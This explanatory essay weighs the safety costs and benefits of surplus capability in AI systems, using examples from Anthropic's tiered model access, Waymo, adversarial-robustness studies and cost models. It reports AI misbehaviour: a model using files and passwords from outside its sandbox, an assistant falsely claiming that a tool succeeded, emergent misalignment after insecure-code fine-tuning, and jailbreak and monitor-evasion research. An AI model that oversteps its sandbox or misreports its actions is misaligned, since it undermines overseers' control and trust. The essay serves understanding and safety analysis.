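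- u₁: reading customer records
- u₂: sending messages to outside addresses
- f: sending customer records to outsiders, which the retailer forbids

A single rule connects them: a system that has both u₁ and u₂ also has f. Spera writes cl(A) for the "closure" of a set of capabilities A, which is everything that a system starting with A can end up being able to do. A system is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. Here:

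cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

A component that reads records and a component that sends messages can each be safe alone, but together they can leak the records. This can happen only when some step requires two or more capabilities at once. If every step required only one, one of the components could already reach any outcome the combined system could reach.

Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied attacks of this kind for decades. The paper adds a precise statement of the problem for AI agents and measures how common such rules are. In 900 recorded tasks from two public collections, 42.6% included at least one step that required several capabilities together. Most such steps are harmless. For example, a program needs both a price and a visa check before it can book a flight. The figure is therefore not the share of tasks that were dangerous,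 but it shows that checking components one by one misses a common kind of dependency.

The remedy is to check the whole system. Spera shows that a computer can calculate the closure quickly, in time roughly proportional to the number and size of the rules. For a company that often combines agents in new ways, Spera suggests listing every smallest unsafe combination of capabilities in advance. A group of individually safe agents is then unsafe only if their pooled capabilities include a combination on the list. Making the list can be very slow for a large system, but the company needs to do it only once for a given set of rules. Spera works for a software company and has a provisional patent on the methods, though this doesn't affect the proof.

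Another of Spera's results is that if a set of capabilities is safe, every smaller set drawn from it is safe too. This seems to favour capability minimization, but it follows from Spera's assumption that capabilities can only make more things possible. The framework leaves out abilities that prevent harm, such as recognising a fraudulent refund request, so it can't show that removing such an ability would be safe.

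Someone also has to write down the capabilities and the rules. That is feasible for a component that only looks up orders, but much harder for a general model, because its developers may not know everything it can do. Spera's proof is therefore a good argument against approving components separately, but not against making them narrow. A whole-system check is more trustworthy if each part has a short, complete list of abilities.

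### One model with two levels of access

AI companies have mostly continued to build general models, but some now restrict who can use the most dangerous abilities. In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, for everyone, and as Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run important infrastructure. Anthropic had tried to reduce the cyber skills of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, during training, but this time it left the skills in the model and controlled access to them.

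Separate AI systems called classifiers check Fable 5's traffic for requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model through distillation. If a classifier detects one, a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic expected this to happen in less than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5 users could work without the cyber restrictions. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry restrictions but with the cyber ones, so that each group would get only the dangerous abilities its work required.

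Similarly, OpenAI gives only vetted researchers and its government and corporate partners unrestricted access to its cyber models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

In early tests of Fable 5's classifiers, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that would get around the safeguards on almost any request, and found none. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such methods completely, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch people before they use them widely.

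In a safety case, a developer who restricts access is arguing that safeguards prevent harm, not that the model is unable to cause it. The dangerous abilities are still in the weights, so anyone who stole the weights or got past the classifiers would have them. But unlike a developer who filters biology out of the training data, Anthropic can adjust the restrictions without retraining the main model and can apply different restrictions to different customers.

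The classifiers mainly protect against misuse. They do much less to stop an agent from choosing a bad method for a legitimate task, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model and Anthropic expects them to be about equally well aligned. Sending questions about viruses to another model would not prevent the kind of overreach Mythos 5 showed in the sandbox tests, such as using files or passwords from outside the sandbox.

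The restrictions are also based on what is dangerous rather than what a product needs, so an assistant running on Fable 5 would keep most of the functions it doesn't need. It could still discuss microbiology, though sometimes with the help of a weaker model.

### What the biology restrictions cost

Even if a weaker model takes over in less than 5% of sessions on average, those sessions may be concentrated in one group of users. Suppose biologists account for 20 of every 1,000 sessions, and the weaker model takes over in all 20. Biologists then never get to use the better model for their work, though only 2% of all sessions are affected.

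Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology requests at launch. Harmful and useful biology can look very similar. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, for example, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A malicious user can therefore present a dangerous project as ordinary research. Anthropic believed that Fable 5 could seriously help such a user, and that building a classifier precise enough to tell harmful requests from useful ones would delay the release by weeks or months. It chose a crude classifier so that people in other fields could start using the model sooner.

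In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. In the company's tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 could now answer the requests that were no longer diverted, which included questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork. By Anthropic's later standard, then, most of the biology requests that the original classifier diverted in these tests were acceptable.

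The improvement would be less impressive if the new classifier also let through more of the dangerous requests. Anthropic checked that it still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but gives no figures for how many it misses. Diverted users still got an answer from a highly capable model, so they lost only the difference in capability between the two models. That difference matters little for a question about a sore throat, but could matter a great deal for designing a drug.

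Professional biologists gained the least from the change. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic admits that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A better classifier may not solve this, because a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker could type the same question, and the provider needs to know who is asking to tell them apart.

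Anthropic has set up a verification programme that gives life-science professionals access to several of its models with looser biology restrictions. This should help established laboratories, but small companies and independent researchers may find it harder to prove that their work is legitimate. Verification also can't guarantee that an approved user is honest or that nobody has stolen their login. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests, so even verified users have to let the company store their research questions.

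## How general capability can make a system safer

Anthropic's first biology filter mostly inconvenienced people, by sending harmless questions to a weaker model. The best argument for surplus capability goes further and says that removing unneeded abilities can itself cause accidents:

1. Nobody can list every situation a system will meet.
2. In some of the unlisted situations, acting safely takes an ability that none of the listed ones calls for.
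3. Nobody can tell in advance which ability that will be.
4. A developer who removes everything the specification doesn't call for will therefore sometimes remove the ability that would have prevented an accident.

Suppose a customer asks the retailer's assistant for a refund on a bottle of bleach, and mentions that she has just used it with a descaler and feels dizzy. An assistant that knows only about orders would send her a returns label, but one that knows some chemistry could tell her to leave the room and call for help. The same knowledge could do harm if the assistant guessed when another customer asked which products are safe to mix.

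The first premise is hard to dispute. Car makers that follow ISO 21448 must already search for hazards that nobody has listed, and a heavily used system will meet rare situations regularly. If one mile in a million (an invented figure) contains something nobody listed, a fleet that drives two million miles a week will meet about 100 such situations a year.

The fact that extra ability sometimes prevents accidents does not mean it prevents more than it causes. One could also object, correctly, that if the assistant needs chemistry to be safe, then chemistry was never surplus and the specification was wrong. But the retailer has to decide which abilities to remove before it knows that a dizzy customer will write in.

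### A burning car on a clear road

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives a good example from driverless taxis. A vehicle is on fire in the road ahead, but there is enough clear space to drive past it. The company's system would handle this in four steps:

1. A fast component combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. It finds a vehicle and an open lane.
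2. A slower component analyses the camera images. This is a vision-language model, which learns from both pictures and text. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general model, and fine-tuned it on driving data. It can treat the fire as a reason to stay away, and sends a signal that favours turning round or taking another route.
3. A third component uses both sets of results to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path.
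4. A separate validation layer checks the path.

The validation layer might not catch the danger by itself. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), it checks for collisions and for violations of physical limits or traffic laws. A path through an open lane could pass all these checks. Engineers could add a rule about burning vehicles, but then they would need another for fallen power lines and another for a crowd running the other way. A general model has probably learned about all three from its training data, without anyone having to list them.

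Waymo limits its general model to supplying "hints" while faster components drive, because it says vision-language models are too slow to control a car in real time and poor at judging space. Whatever else the model learned from Gemini can affect what happens on the road only by changing the car's path. Waymo's largest models are also too big to fit in a car, so it trains smaller ones to copy them, and these may lack some of the capability that driving doesn't require.

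The burning car illustrates the argument but is not evidence that the method works. Waymo has an interest in telling this story. It shares an owner, Alphabet, with Google, and *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) describes the 2025 post as an attempt to build trust after deadly incidents involving pets. Waymo reports a more than tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers, but that figure is for the whole system. It doesn't measure how often the vision-language model changes a car's route, or how well the cars would do without it.

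Waymo's record is mixed. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the company's cars keep meeting situations they aren't prepared for. In August 2026, Waymo cited a police officer's hand signals as a case where vision-language models become crucial. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that in November the company recalled its taxis over problems with closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections. California had just barred the cars from its freeways after several incidents, including one in which a Waymo tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. General knowledge may have helped in other, unreported cases, but it wasn't enough in these.

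### Rare events in a simulator

General knowledge can also help before a car reaches the road. Waymo (2026) built a simulator on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes. Genie 3 was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, and Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can describe a scene in words, and the simulator generates what the car's sensors would detect. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded street with floating furniture, and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road.

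According to Waymo, most companies train their simulators only on data from their own cars. Few fleets have recorded an elephant, so few of these simulators can draw on footage of one. Genie 3 learned about elephants from videos unrelated to driving, which makes that knowledge an unneeded function by most definitions of the task.

This is one of the safest ways to use surplus capability, because the general model has no control over a real car. Its simulations can still be misleading. A simulated elephant might move unlike a real one, and a car could then pass the test without being able to handle a real elephant. Waymo shows many impressive scenes but doesn't report how well practice in them carries over to real roads.

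### Unfamiliar data

Researchers can test whether broad training helps by giving a model data unlike the examples it learned its task from. *nnFoundation* (2026) did this with medical scans. It compared models trained from scratch on one set of scans with models that first went through pretraining on a large, varied collection. Each model then had to mark structures in scans from other hospitals, with different scanners and patients. The score was the Dice coefficient, which measures how well the model's region A overlaps with the correct region B:

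Dice = 100 × 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

A perfect match scores 100. Training from scratch gave 70.4 on the unfamiliar scans, 87.4% of the score on familiar ones. Pretraining added 4.5 points on the unfamiliar scans and raised the share retained by 1.4%. These figures imply that the score on familiar scans also rose, from about 81 to about 84. Most of the benefit was therefore margin, meaning greater accuracy on both kinds of scan, and only a little came from a smaller drop on unfamiliar scans.

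Broad pretraining doesn't eliminate the drop in performance on unfamiliar data. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested general models for data in tables, on subjects such as credit, voting and childhood lead exposure. Every model did worse on unfamiliar data in all three datasets. The drop was often small, averaging about 0.019 for models pretrained on real data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The drop doesn't show that a narrower model would have done better.

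*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a model can look robust because the test resembles its pretraining data. This is a problem for a researcher studying how models handle truly new situations. It matters less to a passenger in a driverless taxi, who benefits if the model has already seen many pictures of burning cars. But it does mean that broad pretraining helps most with situations that are new to the product's designers but well represented in the pretraining data.

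For a well-defined task on familiar data, a narrow model can be the better choice. Rathi and Radford needed a classifier to pick out medical words for their filtering experiments. They first tried a general language model with 395 million parameters, which scored 0.812 on a measure that penalizes both missed words and false alarms. They then trained a pair of small models, with 122 million parameters in total, on educational web pages, and the pair scored 0.880.

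### Larger models under attack

Attackers create unfamiliar inputs on purpose. Earlier research conflicted on whether larger models resist such inputs better, so Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested the question in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They trained models with 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters on simple tasks such as detecting spam, then searched for short strings of text that would make a model give the wrong answer when added to a message.

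Size alone didn't reliably help. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, one model did worse than another despite being more than 50 times as large.

Size helped more once Howe and colleagues trained the models to resist attacks. In each round of this adversarial training, they attacked the model, added the attacks, successful or not, to a pool, and trained the model on a mix of attacked and ordinary messages. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models learned from fewer examples, though each example took more computing.

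They then moved the hostile text from the end of the message to a point 90% of the way through. Larger models kept most of their resistance, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the text was at the beginning, no model resisted reliably.

A specification based on ordinary spam would not have included this advantage. The smallest model classified at least 98.0% of ordinary messages correctly and the largest at least 99.0%, so a company that required 98% could have used the smallest and considered the largest model's extra size wasteful. Yet some of that extra size protected against an attack that nobody had trained either model to resist. This is probably the best experimental evidence that surplus capability can make a system safer, and it concerns margin, since the task was still to detect spam.

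Attackers kept the advantage overall. Suppose the computing an attacker needs to maintain a 2% success rate grows in proportion to Dˢ, where D is the computing used for adversarial training. Howe and colleagues found s below 1 at every model size, so doubling D less than doubled the computing an attacker needed. If s were 0.5, for example, the attacker would need about 1.4 times as much. Larger models started from a better position, so defenders might eventually gain the advantage if that trend continued, but the models tested were far smaller than today's largest.

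In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) studied safety classifiers that monitor other models. They trained the classifiers on a restricted set of conversations, then tested them on seven kinds of failure that the set left out. In one kind, the assistant told the user that a tool had worked when it had returned an error. Larger classifiers did better, but classifiers often missed failures unlike their training examples.

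Feng and colleagues added detectors that measure how unusual a conversation is, for example by how badly a language model predicts its words. This raised the share of failures caught from 39% to 45%, a bigger gain than they got from using a classifier 20 times as large. A company with a limited budget might therefore do better to add a second, simpler check than to buy more general ability. The combined system still missed more than half of the failures.

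### What a model needs to know to behave well

Much of a model's good behaviour depends on understanding things outside its task, which a specification for that task wouldn't mention. To follow the instruction "don't promise a delivery date we can't meet", the retailer's assistant has to recognise that "you'll have it for the wedding" is a promise. To refuse to help a stalker, it has to recognise that a man asking where his ex-wife's parcel went may want her new address. It also needs some geography to catch the mistake if it drafts a reply saying that a parcel will go by road from Glasgow to Tasmania overnight.

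A generally capable checker can still miss errors if it has the same weaknesses as the model it checks. Waymo uses an AI "Critic" to look for bad driving, so that the driving model isn't left "grading its own homework". But the Critic and the driving model come from the same underlying model, so the Critic may miss some of the driving model's mistakes.

A model also needs to know about the behavior it is supposed to avoid. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this with toxic language. They pretrained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They expected that a model that had seen plenty of abuse would represent it more clearly internally, making it easier to suppress without disturbing other abilities.

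They tried two main ways to suppress it. One was a written instruction to be respectful. The other, called steering, finds the direction in the model's internal numbers that separates toxic from harmless text, then shifts those numbers away from toxicity as the model writes. The table gives toxicity scores on one of their two tests, from 0 to 100:

| Method | Clean data only | 10% of data from 4chan |
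|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Written instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan model did better than the clean model after every treatment, although it was worse without treatment. Strong steering made it noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Weak steering did little damage, and the weakly steered 4chan model still did better than the strongly steered clean model. The benefit shrank when 4chan supplied more than about 10% of the training data. With strong steering, an automated jailbreak also succeeded less often against the 4chan model (38.5%) than against the clean one (46%).

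The result shows that deleting unwanted material can make unwanted behaviour harder to control, but these models are tiny by current standards, and it doesn't follow that abusive text is good for models in general. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) offers a similar explanation for its own results with stories about AI. Its helpful stories often show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, whereas filtered data contains few such choices.

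Filtering out toxic text has sometimes left models easier to attack, as O'Brien and colleagues note, but filtering out technical knowledge doesn't seem to have the same effect. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions. The model that had never seen medical words refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing more ordinary requests. They suggest that this model only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That wouldn't work for insults, which mostly use common words. It also allows only crude control, because the filtered models struggled to tell one branch of medicine from another. A model needs to know more about a subject to answer some questions and refuse others than to refuse them all, which may require very little knowledge.

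### When narrow training has broad effects

A company might try to get a narrow system by fine-tuning a general model on one job. Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that this can make the model behave badly outside that job. They fine-tuned models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and gave no warning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the resulting models also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

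The bad examples mattered as well as the narrowness of the training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the original experiments found no such effect after training on secure code, or on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. Dubiński and colleagues later found that training on the teaching version could also make GPT-4.1 misbehave if a question contained cues from the training examples.

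The effect is real but far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 openly available models. Only two showed it consistently, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found it in all four models it tested, all of them large. Schreiber and Goldstein could often prevent the effect by stopping training early, when models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-coding skill but hadn't yet begun to misbehave elsewhere. However, all 12 models they trained on reckless medical advice became more misaligned, and stopping early could not prevent this without losing more than a tenth of the skill.

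Diluting bad training examples with ordinary ones can hide misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard test questions, but the rate rose to 22.3% when it was instructed to answer in the format of a Python program.

These experiments give good reason not to assume that narrow training has narrow effects. If the retailer fine-tuned a large model on old chats in which staff put customers off with dishonest excuses, the resulting assistant might be dishonest about other things too. Fine-tuning changes how the model tends to behave but leaves most of its general abilities intact, so the retailer would have to test its behaviour on topics far removed from customers' orders.

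However, the results on emergent misalignment are a poor argument for keeping surplus capability. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the effect tended to be worse in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity. A small model that knew only about parcels would have far fewer other behaviours to corrupt. Emergent misalignment is therefore a reason to be wary of narrowing a general model by fine-tuning, and perhaps to prefer a system that was never general.

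### Margin, or something more?

The stronger experimental results mostly support margin. Pretraining helped the radiology models mark scans, and greater size helped the spam detectors catch spam. A developer could accept both findings and still want to remove every unneeded function. That may be hard, because developers of language models usually gain margin by training on more text about all subjects, which also adds unneeded functions.

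The retailer's assistant never needs to produce abuse or help with fraud or stalking, but it needs to know enough about them to recognise and reliably avoid them, as its specification requires. The retailer could move some of that knowledge into a separate classifier that reads each conversation and can only block replies. The classifier would still need to understand a great deal, but users couldn't get it to write harmful content because it can't write at all.

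The burning car and the bleach come closest to requiring functions that the assigned task does not, but the evidence is weakest for these cases. It consists mainly of plausible examples, and nobody has published a count of accidents that such knowledge prevented. The examples also support extra knowledge more than extra permissions. The assistant can give the dizzy customer the sentence of advice she needs without access to anyone's order history. Permission to call an ambulance might occasionally help too, but the customer can usually call one herself.

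### Stopping or handing over

A narrow system doesn't need to handle every situation if it can stop or pass control to a person. This is the obvious solution for most of the retailer's work. If the assistant can't understand a complaint about a missing shoe, it can put the customer in a queue, since an hour's wait won't make the problem worse.

Stopping is less reliable on a road. In 2026 an empty Waymo blocked emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion at a Dallas apartment building, and a deputy constable had to drive it away (DeLatte, 2026, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*). The US road safety regulator has identified a pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders and wants their makers to fix it (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*).

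Handing over can also fail when many systems need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat dark lights as four-way stops but sometimes send a person a request to confirm. So many requests came in at once that a backlog formed and added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

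This can happen quickly. Suppose, for example, that 20 people can each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total. On an ordinary day ten requests arrive each minute and hardly anyone waits. If a power cut raises that to 100, the backlog grows by 60 a minute, and 600 cars are waiting after ten minutes. Answering the requests in order may not clear the road. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so people may have to free particular cars first.

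With more general ability, the cars would need human help less often, which would be a safety benefit in a city-wide emergency. But a better narrow rule for dark traffic lights would also reduce the need for help, and the cars already had a rule that worked at thousands of intersections. A company could also employ more people to provide that help, or limit how many cars it operates in one area.

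The hardest part of handing over is knowing when to do it. A narrow system may not detect that anything is wrong, and an assistant might process the bleach message as a normal return. Detectors for unusual inputs can help, but Feng and colleagues' best results suggest that they will miss many of them. They can also raise false alarms over messages that are merely unusual, such as one in a language missing from their training data.

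The retailer could protect the dizzy customer with a fixed rule that shows emergency advice and alerts a member of staff whenever someone mentions feeling ill. The rule requires no knowledge of chemistry, but someone has to think of it beforehand, and it might miss a customer who writes only that her eyes are streaming. A general model would probably be better at detecting that message. The retailer could allow the general model only to pass conversations to a person, while a narrower system answered the questions about parcels.

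## Costs, savings and when surplus is worth its risk

Using a narrow system for parcels and a general model to monitor for problems might be safer, but the retailer would have to build or buy the narrow system. Renting a general model for everything is much easier, so a company needs a good reason to do anything else.

### Why companies rent general models

Everyone who uses a general model shares the cost of training it. If, hypothetically, a model costs $500 million to train and 50,000 companies rent it, each company's share is $10,000. A retailer would not spend $500 million on its own model to answer questions about parcels, and a developer would not spend that much on a separate model for each customer.

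The buyer also has very little to build. A narrow system needs labelled examples, an established method and specialist engineers. Relins and Birks point out that a general model needs only a prompt for each new use. A shop that opened last week has no past conversations to train on, but it could have an assistant running by the afternoon.

Prices are also falling fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. If a support conversation cost as much as one of those questions, the retailer's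 million conversations a year would have cost $300,000 at the first price and $400 at the second.

The retailer's real savings would probably be smaller. The fall in cost slows from about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new to 4.7-fold a year two years later, and Roodman and Bye warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to market costs. One reader of their article replied that companies also pay for retries, checking and human approval of important actions, and expected those costs to fall much more slowly.

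A company gets the full benefit of falling prices only if it stays at the same level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the price of running the most capable models rose 3- to 18-fold. A retailer that always moves to the newest model pays for more surplus capability, and its bill may go up.

### The case for small models

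Researchers at the chipmaker Nvidia argue in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) that AI agents don't need a large general model for most of their work. They define a small model as one that runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one user, which in 2025 covered most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They report that a model with seven billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion.

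Their main argument is that an agent uses only a small part of what its model can do. Developers write long prompts to restrict a general model to a few skills and break big jobs into simple, repetitive steps. Many of those steps produce output that other software needs in an exact format. A small model trained on one format may be less likely to lapse into another.

To switch, a company would record the requests its agent sends to the large model, remove personal information, group similar requests, and fine-tune a small model for each group. The researchers suggest that 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough. The retailer would collect that many in a few weeks, but a small shop might take years.

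The researchers estimate that small models could handle 60% of the requests in MetaGPT (an agent that imitates a software company), 40% in Open Operator (which automates workflows) and 70% in Cradle (which operates software through its screen). They based these educated guesses on what each agent does, and didn't test them by swapping in small models.

If a small model handles 60% of the requests that used to go to a large one, at a twentieth of the cost per request, the bill falls to 0.4 + 0.6/20 = 43% of what it was. Making the small model cheaper barely helps, since even a free one would leave the bill at 40%. The saving depends mostly on what share of requests still goes to the large model.

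One objection the researchers discuss is that a larger model of the same generation understands language better, even on a narrow task. They reply that fine-tuning can make a small model reliable enough and that the individual steps are simple. Other critics say that cost comparisons often omit the expense of setting up the hardware and paying people to maintain it, and that a specialised model is harder to keep busy. A large provider can serve other customers while the retailer's are asleep, but the retailer's own chips would sit idle. The researchers concede that the "jury is still out" on these points.

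For the retailer, an engineer's wages may outweigh the savings. If it spends $20,000 a year on a rented model (an invented figure), cutting the bill to 43% of that would save $11,400, enough to pay an engineer for only a short time. If prices keep falling as they have, the retailer could save more than that within a year without changing anything.

Using a small model also improves safety less than one might hope, because a small model can still have a wide range of abilities. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. These models can write Python and discuss microbiology.

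Many designs would keep a large model in reserve. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends small models by default and large ones for the hardest cases, including safety-critical judgements. This is sensible if the system can recognise those cases, but the large model's unneeded functions remain, and a customer might reach them by asking a hard enough question.

### What it costs to show that a system is safe

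Price comparisons usually leave out the cost of testing whether the system is safe. Relins and Birks argue that developers of a narrow tool do much of this work to get the tool working. With a general model they can skip it, so safety testing happens only if someone decides to pay for it.

The extra testing can be expensive. If the retailer pays staff $2 to assess each of 10,000 conversations, the test costs $20,000. If the supplier changes the model three times a year and the retailer retests each time, the cost is $60,000 a year. Automated tests are cheaper but can give misleading results. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study of programming tasks in which work that passed the automatic checks was often unfit for use.

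Companies can share some of this cost, just as they share the cost of training. A developer can test once, for all its customers, whether its model gives dangerous help with weapons. But only the retailer can test whether the assistant leaks addresses through the retailer's order-lookup tool.

### A decision rule

Surplus capability is a net liability when:

expected harm after safeguards > value of the failures it prevents + money it saves

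Expected harm is the probability of each harm multiplied by its size, summed over all harms. Only the difference in expected harm matters when choosing between a more capable model and a narrow one, so a harm that is equally likely with both cancels out.

Suppose the retailer has a million support conversations a year and each failure costs it $5, mostly in staff time and refunds. All the figures here are invented:

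| | Narrow model | General model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that fail | 4% | 2% |
| Yearly cost of failures | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Yearly running costs | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| Total | $300,000 | $160,000 |

The general model is $140,000 a year better before counting rare, serious harms. If it adds a probability p each year of a $10 million harm, such as a leak of every customer's address, the two options break even when:

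p × $10,000,000 = $140,000, so p = 1.4%

That is about once in 71 years. For a harm of $10 billion, the break-even probability is 1.4 in 100,000.

These thresholds depend heavily on the other figures. If showing that the general model is safe costs $60,000 a year more than showing that the narrow one is, the general model's advantage shrinks to $80,000 and the threshold for the $10 million harm falls to 0.8%. The general model might also prevent some serious harms, as with the customer who felt dizzy after mixing bleach and descaler. A 1% yearly chance of preventing a $10 million harm would be worth another $100,000 and would raise the original threshold to 2.4%. Since the experimental evidence for robustness mostly concerns margin, the retailer shouldn't assume a large benefit of this kind without testing.

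Safeguards can change whether the general model is worth its risk. If p is 2%, the expected harm is $200,000 and the model has an expected net cost of $60,000. If the retailer spends $20,000 a year restricting the assistant's tools to the logged-in customer's orders, and this cuts p to 0.2%, the expected harm falls to $20,000. The model then has an expected net benefit of $100,000 after paying for the restriction.

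The retailer should also apply the rule to each function separately. Suppose that letting the assistant email any address saves $2,000 a year and accounts for half of the original 2% risk. The expected harm from that permission is $100,000, so the retailer should remove it whichever model it chooses. Most of the savings in this example probably come from margin, while much of the danger comes from unneeded functions and permissions, so a company that can keep the margin and remove a dangerous permission does better than one that accepts or rejects both.

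### Harm that falls on other people

The calculation assumes that the retailer pays for all the harm it causes, which is unrealistic for a $10 billion harm. Suppose someone uses the assistant to write a self-spreading program that shuts down hospitals. If the retailer is worth $100 million, its owners can lose only about that much before the company is bankrupt. That is 1% of the harm, and others would bear the rest.

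The retailer's private threshold is therefore $140,000 / $100,000,000 = 0.14%, or 140 in 100,000. The threshold that counts everyone's losses is 1.4 in 100,000, so the retailer's is 100 times too lax. If the true probability is 50 in 100,000, the retailer expects to lose $50,000 a year from the harm and still gain $90,000 overall, while society as a whole expects to lose $5 million a year. The retailer's managers could reach this result honestly, using accurate figures.

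Liability rules like those Aguirre proposes would help by making the model's developer, which is usually richer, pay as well. But a court can't collect more than the defendants have, and it acts only after the harm. For harms too large for anyone to repay, somebody has to set limits in advance.

The private calculation can also be too strict, because the retailer doesn't collect all the benefits either. If its assistant saves a customer from poisoning, most of the value goes to the customer.

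It also matters whether a criminal could get the same help elsewhere. If anyone can rent the underlying model directly, the retailer's chat window may add little to the total risk of misuse, unless it offers more anonymity or weaker monitoring. When it adds little, the developer's decision to release the model matters far more. Access to the model elsewhere is less relevant to attacks on the retailer's own customers, because the attacker needs the retailer's tools and data.

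### A flight-control component and a public frontier model

The same rule gives a much clearer answer for aircraft. Suppose a manufacturer could save $1 million a year by putting a general model in the landing system of a large fleet, and that a crash does $1 billion of harm. The break-even probability of an extra crash is 0.1% a year for the whole fleet. If the fleet makes a million landings a year, that is one extra crash in a billion landings. Showing by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that the risk is no higher than this would take about three billion landings without a crash.

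The ability to discuss microbiology doesn't make landings safer, so it has no benefit to offset its risk. More accurate steering is welcome, but removing unneeded functions is the right default here unless engineers can limit what the model affects, as they did in the runway-alignment case by restricting its output to two numbers.

A frontier model that anyone can use is harder to judge, because no single specification defines which of its abilities are surplus. Virology is useless to the retailer but essential to a vaccine laboratory. The possible benefits and harms are also both very large. Using invented figures again, if a model is worth $50 billion a year to its users and could contribute to a $10 trillion catastrophe, the break-even probability of that catastrophe is 0.5% a year.

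That figure is too generous. The developer can restrict its model's most dangerous ability and still release the others, so their value can't justify the risk of that ability. Suppose it could keep $49.9 billion of the $50 billion annual value while giving advanced virology only to verified scientists. Unrestricted access to virology would then add only $100 million a year. If nearly all the danger comes from that access, the break-even probability is 1 in 100,000.

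### Purpose and generality in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025).

The Act classifies a product mainly by what its provider intends it to do. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) explains that the intended purpose comes from the provider's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documents. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk area, but not answering questions about parcels. If the documents consistently limit the assistant to orders, it isn't a high-risk system, even though the same model could rank job applicants. Unneeded functions therefore have little effect on how a product is classified.

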